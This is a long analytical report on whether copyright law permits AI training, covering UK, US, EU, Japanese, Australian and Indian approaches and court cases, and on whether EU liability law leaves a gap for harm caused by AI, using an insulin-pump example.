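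Both sides criticised the opt-out for opposite reasons. Creators said it would be so hard to use that developers would end up with almost everything. Several developers of large models said it could be made easy to use, and that so many owners would then opt out that the exception would be worth little. Officials concluded that they could not predict how many works would remain available.

The opt-out, which the government had presented as a way to remove doubt, would also have raised new legal questions. Alina Trapova, writing for University College London's law institute, listed several from the European experience. It was unclear whether an owner could opt out after a developer had already copied the work, whether a notice on one website would cover copies on another, and whether a collecting society could opt out for all its members. Others asked what would happen if only one of two songwriters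 opted out. OpenAI worried that it would have to check for new opt-outs before every training run. A carefully drafted statute could answer most of these questions.

On 18 March 2026 the UK government announced that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. It also decided not to pursue the broad exception for the time being, and not to change the law on models trained abroad because it thought the courts should settle that question. It left the two existing exceptions alone because it did not think they were a significant obstacle to licensing. In 2024 the temporary-copies exception had been one of only two points that officials wanted to clarify. In 2026 they wrote that developers could rely on it when its conditions were met, but did not say whether training meets them. The ambiguity that ministers had wanted to remove remained, but they no longer treated it as urgent.

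Officials did propose to remove a different ambiguity. The 1988 Act protects original works that a computer generates without a human author. But courts now test originality by asking whether a work reflects its author's own creative choices, so it is hard to see how a work without an author could pass. The text of the statute really is confusing on this point. Officials found little evidence that anyone had relied on the provision, and proposed to repeal it. Legal uncertainty does little harm when nobody acts on it, and this uncertainty was easy to end because few people had anything to lose.

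The government published its report twelve days after the Lords committee's, and only partly met the committee's requests. The committee wanted ministers to rule out an exception with an opt-out, but ministers said only that they no longer preferred one. It also wanted a legal duty on developers to disclose their training data. Ministers instead proposed to develop best practice with the industry, which might inform later legislation. The committee had also asked for a prompt public statement that commercial developers in the UK should obtain licences, and a final decision within twelve months, by March 2027. Ministers responded to calls for speed by saying they would "take the time needed to get this right".

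One idea ministers kept open was a narrower exception for science and research, which might exclude models whose output competes with the works they copied. It could help a university that wants to turn its research into a product, since it is unclear whether the existing exception covers this. It would not help the Leeds company, whose travel guides would compete with the guidebooks it had copied.

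## Can courts or statutes settle it? Copyright in the United States and the European Union

While Britain argued about whether to legislate, the United States left copyright disputes over AI training to its courts, and the European Union relied on a general exception it had adopted in 2019. American judges have since issued several rulings but have not settled in general whether AI training infringes copyright. By mid-November 2026, the EU's highest court had not ruled on whether the 2019 exception covers generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound.

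### Two sides that both call the law settled

People in a lawsuit rarely tell the judge that the law is unclear, because each side wants the judge to find that the law already favours it. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence in 2020 for training a rival product on Westlaw's material. Law360 quoted a Thomson Reuters spokesperson as saying that this material "is not 'fair use' and cannot be used without our consent". Ross called the trial judge's reasoning "wrong".

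In June 2026 Ross's lawyer told the Third Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that heard the case, that one of its own April decisions required it to reverse the ruling. On his account the law was clear enough for a summary reversal, yet he also warned that the ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution".

In court, OpenAI argues that training is fair use because AI transforms the works it learns from. In 2025, according to TechSpot, it also looked to the Trump administration's forthcoming AI Action Plan to help resolve the copyright disputes, saying that America needed this to stay ahead of China. Like the industry's lobbying in Britain, this request is weak evidence that OpenAI privately doubts its fair use argument. Competition with China is a reason for the law to permit training, but it isn't evidence that the law already does. The plan, published in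 July 2025, did not deal with copyright.

Rights holders also expressed their certainty to Congress. In 2025 the attorney Maxwell Pritt told senators that AI companies were "running the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history". *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that he rejected the fair use defence and asked for stronger enforcement, much as British copyright owners did.

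### Thomson Reuters v Ross

Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. Ross wanted to build a search engine that answered a lawyer's question with passages from the decisions themselves, which anyone may copy. It hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages, graded from great to irrelevant. LegalEase's writers took thousands of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes. Thomson Reuters argues that it had earlier refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026).

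The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, changed his mind about when headnotes are protected. In 2023 he thought it depended on how closely a headnote overlapped with the court's own words. By February 2025, the ABA Journal reported, he had decided that an editor who distils a decision can be creative, as a sculptor is. He found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair, and he left the other headnotes in dispute, more than 19,000, for trial. Because the judge himself was unsure, a lawyer advising Ross before 2025 could hardly have been confident of the outcome.

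The Third Circuit upheld his ruling on 29 September 2026. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes had a creative spark, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose in order to compete directly with Westlaw, which it named in its advertising. She also noted that Ross's AI was not generative, because it only returned passages that judges had already written.

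Commentators soon overstated the ruling's reach. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reported that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging, which is far broader than the holding Montgomery-Reeves set out at the start of her opinion. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's (2026) *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* expected litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

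Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling from the other side. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, because protecting the words would mean protecting the idea. The Alliance, which speaks for authors who want their work widely read, thinks the judges misapplied the doctrine to headnotes. Ross had similarly complained that a sentence nobody owns in a court decision becomes property once an editor copies it into a headnote.

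The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. The largest cases against AI developers are in California and New York, where judges don't have to follow it. More than six years after Thomson Reuters sued, the parties have a binding answer about 2,243 headnotes, but the defendant no longer operates.

### Bartz, Kadrey and the question of harm

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. Authors sued, and ten months later, in June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning the purchased ones, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

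That left a trial over the piracy. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, and the class covered nearly half a million books, so in theory Anthropic could have owed more than $70 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. Mills reports that the court approved the deal in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. The settlement is a better benchmark for piracy, since Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training. It also meant no appeal court reviewed his rulings.

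Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its models on pirated copies of their books, and they lost because they brought no real evidence that the models harmed the market for those books.

The judges disagreed most about which kinds of harm count under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Bibas counted the fees that Thomson Reuters could have earned by licensing headnotes for AI training. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees, because an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is the question the court has to answer. Chhabria instead counted what he called market dilution, in which people could use a model to produce so many competing books that human authors would earn less, even if none of the new books copied theirs. Alsup thought this no more relevant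 than competition from teaching schoolchildren to write well.

Suppose a romance novelist's sales fall from 10,000 copies a year to 6,000 because readers switch to cheap novels written with AI, none of which repeats her plots or sentences. Under Chhabria's approach, the 4,000 lost sales could defeat the developer's defence, but under Alsup's they would not count, and she would need to show that the model supplied readers with copies of her own work.

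Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that parts of both opinions were only dicta, remarks that were not needed to decide the case and that bind nobody. He disagreed with Alsup about pirated books and with Chhabria about dilution, and he reminded senators that the Supreme Court had advised judges in such cases to answer no more than necessary. But if judges follow that advice, the law stays unsettled for longer, and other developers and authors have to bring their own lawsuits to learn how it applies to them.

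### What the government said, and to whom

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, published a report on AI training in May 2025. It concluded that the outcome would depend on which works a developer used, where it got them, what it used them for and what controls it placed on the model's output. According to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*, the Office considered models for "analysis or research" more likely to be fair than models that compete with the works they copied, especially if the developer accessed those works illegally. The Office also endorsed the idea of dilution and recommended letting licensing markets develop without government intervention. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office the day after the report came out, and she challenged her removal in court.

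In March 2026 the White House published recommendations to Congress. In the passage on training, which Giella quotes, the administration said it believes that training does not violate copyright law, but that it "acknowledges arguments to the contrary exist" and would leave the issue to the courts. It advised Congress not to do anything that would influence how judges decide the issue.

Six months later the administration tried to influence the judges itself. The New York Times, several authors and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York, and on 1 September the government filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). The department's lawyers told the court that the country had a strong interest in its "rejecting any argument that training LLMs on copyrighted texts violates copyright law". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of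 model behind ChatGPT.)

The filing also quotes the March document selectively. It states plainly that training "does not violate copyright laws" but omits the rest of the sentence, in which the White House called this a belief and accepted that others disagreed. The administration can leave a question to the courts and still argue one side of it, but in six months it went from acknowledging a dispute to asking a judge to reject every argument on the other side, and no appeal court had ruled on generative AI in between.

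The department's lawyers first separated training from what a model later produces. Training, they argued, copies a text so that the model can learn statistical patterns, which is a different purpose from informing or entertaining a reader, and the copies never reach the public. A harm counts, in their view, only if the public receives a substitute for the author's own expression. A new article that copies nothing protected is not such a substitute, even if it competes for the same readers, because nobody owns a genre. They gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to see how the sentences worked. On Chhabria's logic, they wrote, she would have owed Hemingway something whenever she published.

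Most of this depends on whether training is a use of its own. If it is, it can hardly ever cause the relevant kind of harm, because readers see none of the copies. Chhabria treated training and output together, since developers copy books to build something that writes. He was also concerned about volume, which makes Didion a poor comparison, as one young writer could not flood a market. The department replies that volume does not matter, but whether it does depends on what copyright is for. Dilution is irrelevant if copyright protects only an author's own sentences, but if copyright exists to keep people writing, it is hard to ignore a technology that could make writing unprofitable.

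Ross's customers never saw a headnote either, so the department's reasoning seemed to help Ross, which pointed the appeal judges to the filing. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported Thomson Reuters's reply that the filing did not support a fair use defence, and Ross lost that month.

Matthew Sag, a law professor, has argued for a similar principle for more than a decade. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, calls the filing a huge victory for OpenAI but says the judge is "free to ignore" it. He thinks the department should have put more weight on the number of works. He argues that collective licensing can handle millions of songs but not the billions of texts an advanced model needs. The department took no position on whether licensing was feasible. It argued that only the largest technology companies could afford the fees, and that most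 of the money would go to old media companies.

McSherry and Noble (2026) write for the digital rights group EFF, which filed its own brief in the OpenAI case in October. Their title, *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, presents the publishers' position as a request for new law, which assumes that existing law favours developers. The department made the same assumption when it wrote that a "wholesale rewriting of copyright principles" was a matter for elected representatives. Chhabria, however, thought he was applying the existing fourth factor to new facts. People who call the other side's reading a rewrite are claiming that the law is settled without citing a ruling that settled it.

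### Bills in Congress

Giella lists three proposals from members of Congress that would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material: the COPIED Act, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, and a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Any of them would settle much of the question in copyright owners' favour. The TRAIN Act, which has bipartisan support, would instead let owners see training records to find out whether a developer had used their work. It would make copyright easier to enforce without changing fair use.

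None of the bills had become law by late November 2026, and any that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members, noted that month that existing doctrine governs the area, not an AI-specific statute. Giella introduces the subject by calling copyright an area that "remains unclear". She writes that lawmakers could pass a statute or continue to let the courts shape the law.

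### The European exception

The European Commission proposed a new copyright directive in 2016, and the EU adopted it in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, explains its two exceptions for text and data mining. One lets research organisations, libraries and museums copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Companies have to rely on the other, more general exception, which lets owners opt out. Owners of works online can do so by "machine-readable means".

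The directive defines mining broadly, as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Training fits this definition well, because a developer adjusts a model until it captures patterns in text. Critics reply that legislators had in mind software that finds facts in documents, such as a link between a drug and a side effect, not software that writes articles to replace the ones it analysed.

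The EU's AI Act of 2024 supports the broader reading. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, which would make little sense if the exception did not cover training at all. But this is indirect evidence of what an earlier directive means, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation for the whole EU.

### Like Company v Google

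The Court of Justice of the European Union got its first chance to settle the question in a case from Hungary. Like Company, which runs news sites, sued Google after Google's Gemini chatbot summarised articles from those sites. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, in April 2025 according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. Two of them asked whether training a language model copies press articles and, if so, whether the exception for text and data mining permits it.

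Like Company argued that the exception did not apply because training caused it economic harm and was not scientific research, according to Mondaq. The research argument is weak, since the general exception has no research requirement. The harm argument is stronger because, under the three-step test, an exception may cover only special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice its owner.

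On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the two questions about training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The special right that EU law gives press publishers also covers only online uses of their articles, and he did not regard training as one. An earlier Wolters Kluwer post, *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, called training the "billion-euro question" but thought its connection to the facts "spurious at best".

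Szpunar answered the questions anyway, at unusual length, while warning that on hypothetical points he would sometimes give "a provisional view only". He concluded that training involves copying protected works, rejecting an argument the AI industry had made to the House of Lords, and that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading of the exception. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar thinks the exception generally permits training, but only where the developer had lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Alsup had drawn a similar line in California, but under fair use.

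His firmer advice concerned chatbots that retrieve news articles and answer from them. He thinks this can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances, according to the press office of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 premises about markets in the opinion and found no source for 18 of them. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, and Schrepel says no competition authority has found this. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), an academic paper on the case, acknowledges funding from Google and names as its contact Andres Guadamuz, who had given evidence to the House of Lords. The funding makes Guadamuz a less independent witness than he appeared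 to be, though it does not make the analysis wrong.

The opinion does not bind the judges, but they often follow such advice. They had yet to rule, according to EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026). If they follow the opinion here, they will leave the training question unanswered, and developers will have only a provisional view to rely on.

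### What counts as an opt-out

German judges have had to decide how a copyright owner can opt out. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION, a non-profit association that published a dataset of nearly six billion image links with descriptions. In 2021 LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website to check by computer whether the description matched the image. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated programs.

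In September 2024 a Hamburg court rejected Kneschke's claim because LAION was doing scientific research, and owners cannot opt out of copying for that purpose. The judges added that a notice in ordinary English might well be machine-readable, since AI can now read English. In December 2025 the appeal court also ruled for LAION, but on grounds less favourable to owners. It held that the general exception covered the download too, because Kneschke had not shown that the software of 2021 could recognise and act on such a notice. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

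Under the appeal court's approach, the same sentence on a website could fail as an opt-out in 2021 and succeed in 2026, so a developer would have to know what software could do on the day of each download. An Amsterdam court held in 2024 that newspapers had not validly opted out against a news-monitoring company, because they had blocked only certain named AI crawlers. Clear technical standards would help, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commits its signatories to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the programs it does not want on the site. But when an agency displays a photographer's picture on its website, the agency controls that file, not the photographer.

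Owners also cannot check whether a developer respected their choice. Kochetkov, who analysed forty laws, rulings and policy documents, points out that owners' only routine source of information is the developer's published summary of its training data. He found none that gave authors a general right to be credited when developers train on their work.

### Whether a model stores the works

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns and do not store particular texts. The judges held that the model contained the lyrics, because it could reproduce them, and that storing them there was itself a form of copying. They also held that the mining exception did not apply, because it permits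 copies made to analyse works but not a lasting copy inside the finished product. The ruling was not final, and OpenAI disputed it.

A week earlier, in Getty's case, the English High Court had found no evidence that an image generator contained Getty's photographs. The two rulings are compatible, because GEMA could show the court that the model contained its lyrics, while Getty had no such evidence for its photographs. Under the Munich ruling, European developers might be liable for a model that has memorised a few texts, even if the exception permits everything they do during training. They may not know which texts the model has memorised until somebody prompts it for them.

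In *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, Constantin (2026) contrasts the American filing with recital 106 of the AI Act, under which providers should respect European copyright wherever they train their models. A recital explains a law but does not create a duty by itself. If regulators applied recital 106 strictly, a developer could win on fair use in New York and still have to honour a French publisher's opt-out before selling the model in Paris.

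### Japan, Australia and India

Japan passed a copyright exception in 2018 that took effect in January 2019. It lets people use a work for data analysis, or for any other purpose that does not involve enjoying what the work expresses, unless this would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner. The exception covers companies and has no opt-out. Owners worried about how far it went, so the Agency for Cultural Affairs issued guidance in 2024. The agency suggested that the exception does not cover a developer that trains a model in order to reproduce a particular artist's expression, or one that copies a database its owner sells for analysis. The guidance does not bind courts. The statute settled the ordinary case for developers years before generative AI became popular, but judges must still decide what "unreasonably" means.

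Australia has no general fair use defence, so a developer that copies works there for commercial training usually needs a licence. In August 2025 its Productivity Commission, which advises on economic policy, asked whether the country should adopt a text and data mining exception. The government ruled one out in October and turned to licensing and cheaper ways to enforce small claims. The decision was quick and clear, but the government changed no statute, so it could also be reversed quickly, as the plan leaked a year later suggests.

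In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence, under which developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed and owners could not refuse. Developers would have to pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it. At a hypothetical rate of 1 per cent, a developer earning £100m would owe £1m. If the body shared this equally among two million registered works, the payment would be 50p per work. The scheme would end the argument about permission, but owners and developers would then argue about the rate. Nasscom, which represents Indian technology companies, dissented and wanted an exception for text and data mining instead.

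### What each route settled

| Place | Route and time taken | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawsuits; over six years from the Ross complaint to an appeal ruling | Training a direct competitor on Westlaw's headnotes is not fair use, in three states | Whether training generative models is fair use, and which harms count |
| European Union | Directive adopted in 2019, about two and a half years after its proposal | Companies may mine lawfully accessible works unless owners opt out | Whether this covers generative AI, what a valid opt-out is, and whether models store works |
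| Japan | Statute in 2018, guidance in 2024 | Companies may copy for data analysis | When the harm to owners becomes unreasonable |
| Australia | Government decision in October 2025 | Existing licensing rules stayed in place | Whether the government will keep them |
| India | Committee proposal in December 2025 | Nothing until enacted | The rate, and how to share the money |

European law left a cautious developer with less doubt than American law did. A lawyer in Paris can give fairly confident advice to a company that copies only freely accessible pages, obeys machine-readable opt-outs and tests its model for memorised text, and Szpunar's opinion strengthens that advice. No lawyer in New York could have been as confident before the OpenAI ruling. American courts, though, have given more precise answers about particular conduct. Alsup's ruling, for example, made clear that building a library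 from pirate sites was risky.

Money also affects which questions judges get to answer. Anthropic could have owed tens of billions of dollars, but it settled for a small fraction of that before an appeal court could rule on piracy or on training. Cases with the most at stake are the most likely to settle, so the questions that matter most to the industry may take the longest to reach a binding ruling. Legislatures do not have this problem, though lobbying can stop a bill.

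Courts also need evidence of what AI companies did. Before an American trial, each side can demand the other's documents, which is how the authors suing Anthropic and Meta learned the details of what the companies had downloaded. In Hungary nobody could show that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, so the judges in Luxembourg may never reach the training question, just as the London judges did not in Getty's case. Disclosure rules such as the TRAIN Act would help owners enforce their rights and give judges the facts they need to decide what those rights are.

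## Is there a gap in liability for harm caused by AI?

Like copyright owners, people injured by AI systems often cannot prove what the developer did, because the developer usually holds the records that would explain what went wrong. Campaigners and some legal scholars say this leaves a "liability gap", in which people suffer harm and nobody has to pay for it. Industry groups answer that existing law already covers AI. Each side may be right about different cases, because the phrase "liability gap" is used for both legal questions that no court has decided and facts that a victim cannot prove.

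### One injury, step by step

Imagine a woman with diabetes who wears an insulin pump. Software from a specialist supplier reads her blood sugar, chooses each dose and adapts to her over time. One night the pump delivers far too much insulin, and she suffers a lasting brain injury.

Her lawyer looks for somebody who was at fault, because negligence law, like the fault-based rules in most European countries, makes people pay only if they were careless. The supplier may have tested the software on too few people, the pump's maker may have ignored early complaints, or her clinic may have set the maximum dose too high. Each of them probably owed her reasonable care. This step is still partly an open question because there is little case law on what reasonable care requires of a company whose software keeps changing after the sale, but a judge could start from the safety rules for medical devices.

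Suppose the supplier carelessly skipped some tests of night-time readings. The woman still has to prove that it did, and that the tests would have prevented the overdose. The supplier has the logs and test reports, and she would need an expert to interpret them. The law is clear here, but she may be unable to use it. English and American courts make each side hand over relevant documents, while claimants in much of continental Europe have fewer ways to get them.

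A patient harmed by an insulin pump could sue its maker over a defective product without having to prove fault, since a pump is plainly a product. Her claim would be less certain if she had instead used a phone app that told her how much insulin to inject. The EU's 1985 directive on product liability covered movable goods and did not mention software. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader had a bad skin reaction, but the Court held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. An app that recommends a dose gives advice, as the newspaper column did, but it can also malfunction like a machine.

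Finally, the maker might argue that the software's own behaviour broke the chain of causation, since no human chose that dose. A stranger's deliberate act can sometimes relieve the person who created a danger of liability, but software is not a person in law. A judge would more likely ask whether the harm was foreseeable. English judges usually require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. In a case decided in 1963, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in the explosion. The workmen's employer was liable because it was foreseeable that the lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not. An overdose is the most obvious thing that can go wrong with an insulin pump, even if the software caused it in an unexpected way.

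The law's response is harder to predict when nobody foresaw even the kind of harm that occurred. Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe several views among legal writers. Hubbard thinks American contract and injury law already strikes a fair balance between safety and innovation. Karnow doubts that any of the classic American doctrines can deal with truly autonomous robots, because they all depend on foreseeability. Vladeck would infer liability from the bad outcome itself. Erdélyi and Erdélyi object that this kind of strict liability avoids the problem of foreseeability without solving it. That would matter little to victims, but companies would have to pay for harms that no amount of care could have prevented.

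| Step | Kind of problem | Effect on the woman's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Was anyone at fault? | Partly an open question | Her lawyer cannot be sure what careful testing would have involved |
| Can she prove it? | Problem of proof | The supplier holds the evidence |
| Is software a product? | Open question under older laws | None for a pump, but serious for an app |
| Did the software's behaviour break the chain? | Open question in unusual cases | Probably none, because overdoses are foreseeable |

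### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a remedy, the *AI Liability Directive*, in September 2022. Officials wrote in its memorandum that national fault rules were "not suited to handling liability claims" over AI, because victims might find it impossible or too expensive to prove who was to blame. They added that judges might adapt the rules case by case to reach a just result, which would make it hard for businesses to predict and insure their liability, especially if they traded across borders. They also cited a survey in which companies named liability as a barrier to using AI.

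These two worries partly conflict. If judges apply the old rules strictly, victims lose but companies can predict the outcome. If judges bend the rules, victims may win but companies face uncertainty. The Commission presumably expected some of each across 27 legal systems, but its forecast was not based on a record of what judges had done.

The Commission's public consultation drew 233 responses from 21 member states and beyond. Most respondents agreed that the burden of proof, legal uncertainty and differences between countries' laws were problems. Citizens, consumer groups and academics wanted strong measures, including liability without fault. Most businesses thought this disproportionate, though smaller ones were more willing to accept some help for victims in proving their claims.

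The proposed directive would have helped victims in two main ways. Article 3 would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, meaning one in a category that the EU's AI Act regulates more strictly. The victim would first have had to show that her claim was plausible, and the court would have had to protect trade secrets. If a company she was suing refused to comply, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

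Article 4 dealt with causation. Suppose the woman with the pump proved that the supplier had skipped a legally required test and that the overdose had injured her. The judge would have presumed that the skipped test influenced the dose if that was reasonably likely. The supplier could still have rebutted the presumption, for example by showing that the test covered only screen brightness. For AI systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the judge thought the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

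This would have helped with proof but left most of the other questions unresolved. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the Commission did not define fault, duties of care or foreseeability for accidents involving AI. The proposal also suggested that the new rules would not apply where software only advised a person who made the decision. The directive might therefore not have helped the woman if a nurse had injected the dose the software recommended, even though busy nurses may well trust the software. *Anatomy of a Fall* suggests that judges could have narrowed this exclusion.

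It also concludes that the directive would have done more for victims than for companies, which would still have needed lawyers who knew each country's law. The Commission had promised companies more certainty, but the main effect would probably have been to help victims win more often, which may be a good reason for a law but is a different one. Lawyers would also have had new phrases to argue about, such as "excessively difficult".

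### Who called existing law sufficient

Two days after the Commission published its proposal, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE called the existing framework "robust". In its *New liability rules* (2022), director general Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl said there were "very few AI lawsuits currently ongoing" and not enough evidence for special rules. But there could be few lawsuits because AI had injured few people, or because injured people could not afford to sue. The Commission had argued that AI might deter victims from claiming, so the number of lawsuits could not settle the disagreement.

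DIGITALEUROPE's argument changed after the EU adopted a new directive on product liability. In 2022 the association had wanted only "very minimal updates" to the old rules. By November 2024, it argued in its *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024) that an AI directive was not needed because product liability had "been expanded to cover software". It was entitled to argue from the law as it then stood, but its new argument relied on the sort of change it had earlier thought largely unnecessary.

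Twelve industry bodies repeated the argument in MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). They said the proposed directive would itself add uncertainty and that governments should try the new product liability rules first. One signatory was the European arm of CCIA, which also wanted a new copyright exception in Britain. On both subjects, the association preferred the option that exposed its members to fewer claims.

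The coalition also said that the European Parliament's researchers had "confirmed" the lack of evidence of a clear legal gap. It cited their remark that the Commission's impact assessment had not made clear how the proposal would fit with product liability law. This was a fair criticism of the assessment, but it does not show that victims can already get compensation. A September 2024 study for the Parliament later recommended going further and covering general-purpose AI and other software, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

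Industry makes a stronger argument when it says that companies already divide responsibility by contract. A pump maker can require its software supplier to pay for faults, and a new statute might disturb that arrangement. But the woman who wears the pump has not signed any of these contracts, and they do not help her find out what happened.

Members of the European Parliament disagreed as well. In May 2025 the committee on the internal market voted 32 to 15 to reject the proposal outright, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion* reports that the committee objected to the lack of market data and to the Commission's use of hypothetical scenarios. The complaint was reasonable, but waiting for real cases means waiting until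 people have been injured. The Commission had accepted that the products most likely to need stricter liability were not yet widely on sale.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". This came just after a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation of AI. According to Verfassungsblog, American pressure may have played a part, but the proposal was already in trouble. The Commission formally withdrew it that October. In December the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

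Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave another reason. She argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022 the Commission had presented the same directive as a way to reduce fragmentation. Her concern was reasonable, because each country writes its own law to implement a directive, and those laws may differ. An EU regulation would have avoided the problem because it applies directly in every member state. Two weeks after the February announcement, the Brussels think tank CEPS called for such a regulation in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025).

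Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing "legal uncertainty, corporate power imbalances and a Wild West approach", as quoted by Wiggin. He had been less certain in an earlier committee debate, where he defended the proposal as a way to combine 27 national liability laws but said he would consider dropping it if it added no value, according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

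The Commission did not claim that judges had cleared up the doubts it had described in 2022. In October 2026 Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance" among national governments (Soares 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). So the proposal failed because governments would not agree to it, whether or not there was a gap.

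### Software as a product

The EU did pass the other half of the 2022 package, the new Product Liability Directive. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly includes software in its definition of "product", except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A company that puts its own brand on somebody else's software counts as a manufacturer.

The new directive also gives claimants most of the help with proof that the Commission had wanted for fault claims. If the woman with the pump presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose its evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the pump was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent such injuries, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A massive overdose on an ordinary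 night would probably count as such a malfunction. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect.

If the technology is so complex that she still has excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link, the court will presume it once she shows it is likely. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions. It cannot exclude its liability to her by contract or reduce what it owes her by blaming the clinic.

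A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product came onto the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, but for a pump that it keeps updating, that knowledge includes whatever is learned while the pump remains under its control. The manufacturer can therefore still argue, in a narrow form, that a learning system behaved unforeseeably. Countries may remove this scientific knowledge defence for certain products.

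The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The EU's lawyers accidentally left a gap in the original text, which covered products marketed "after 9 December", while the old directive continued only for products marketed before that date. Neither directive would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the wording to "after 8 December", and the correction was published the following May.

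Delays in passing national laws may cause larger gaps. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, which countries had until 9 December to pass. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. An Austrian harmed by a defective app may therefore have to rely for a while on a statute that does not mention software.

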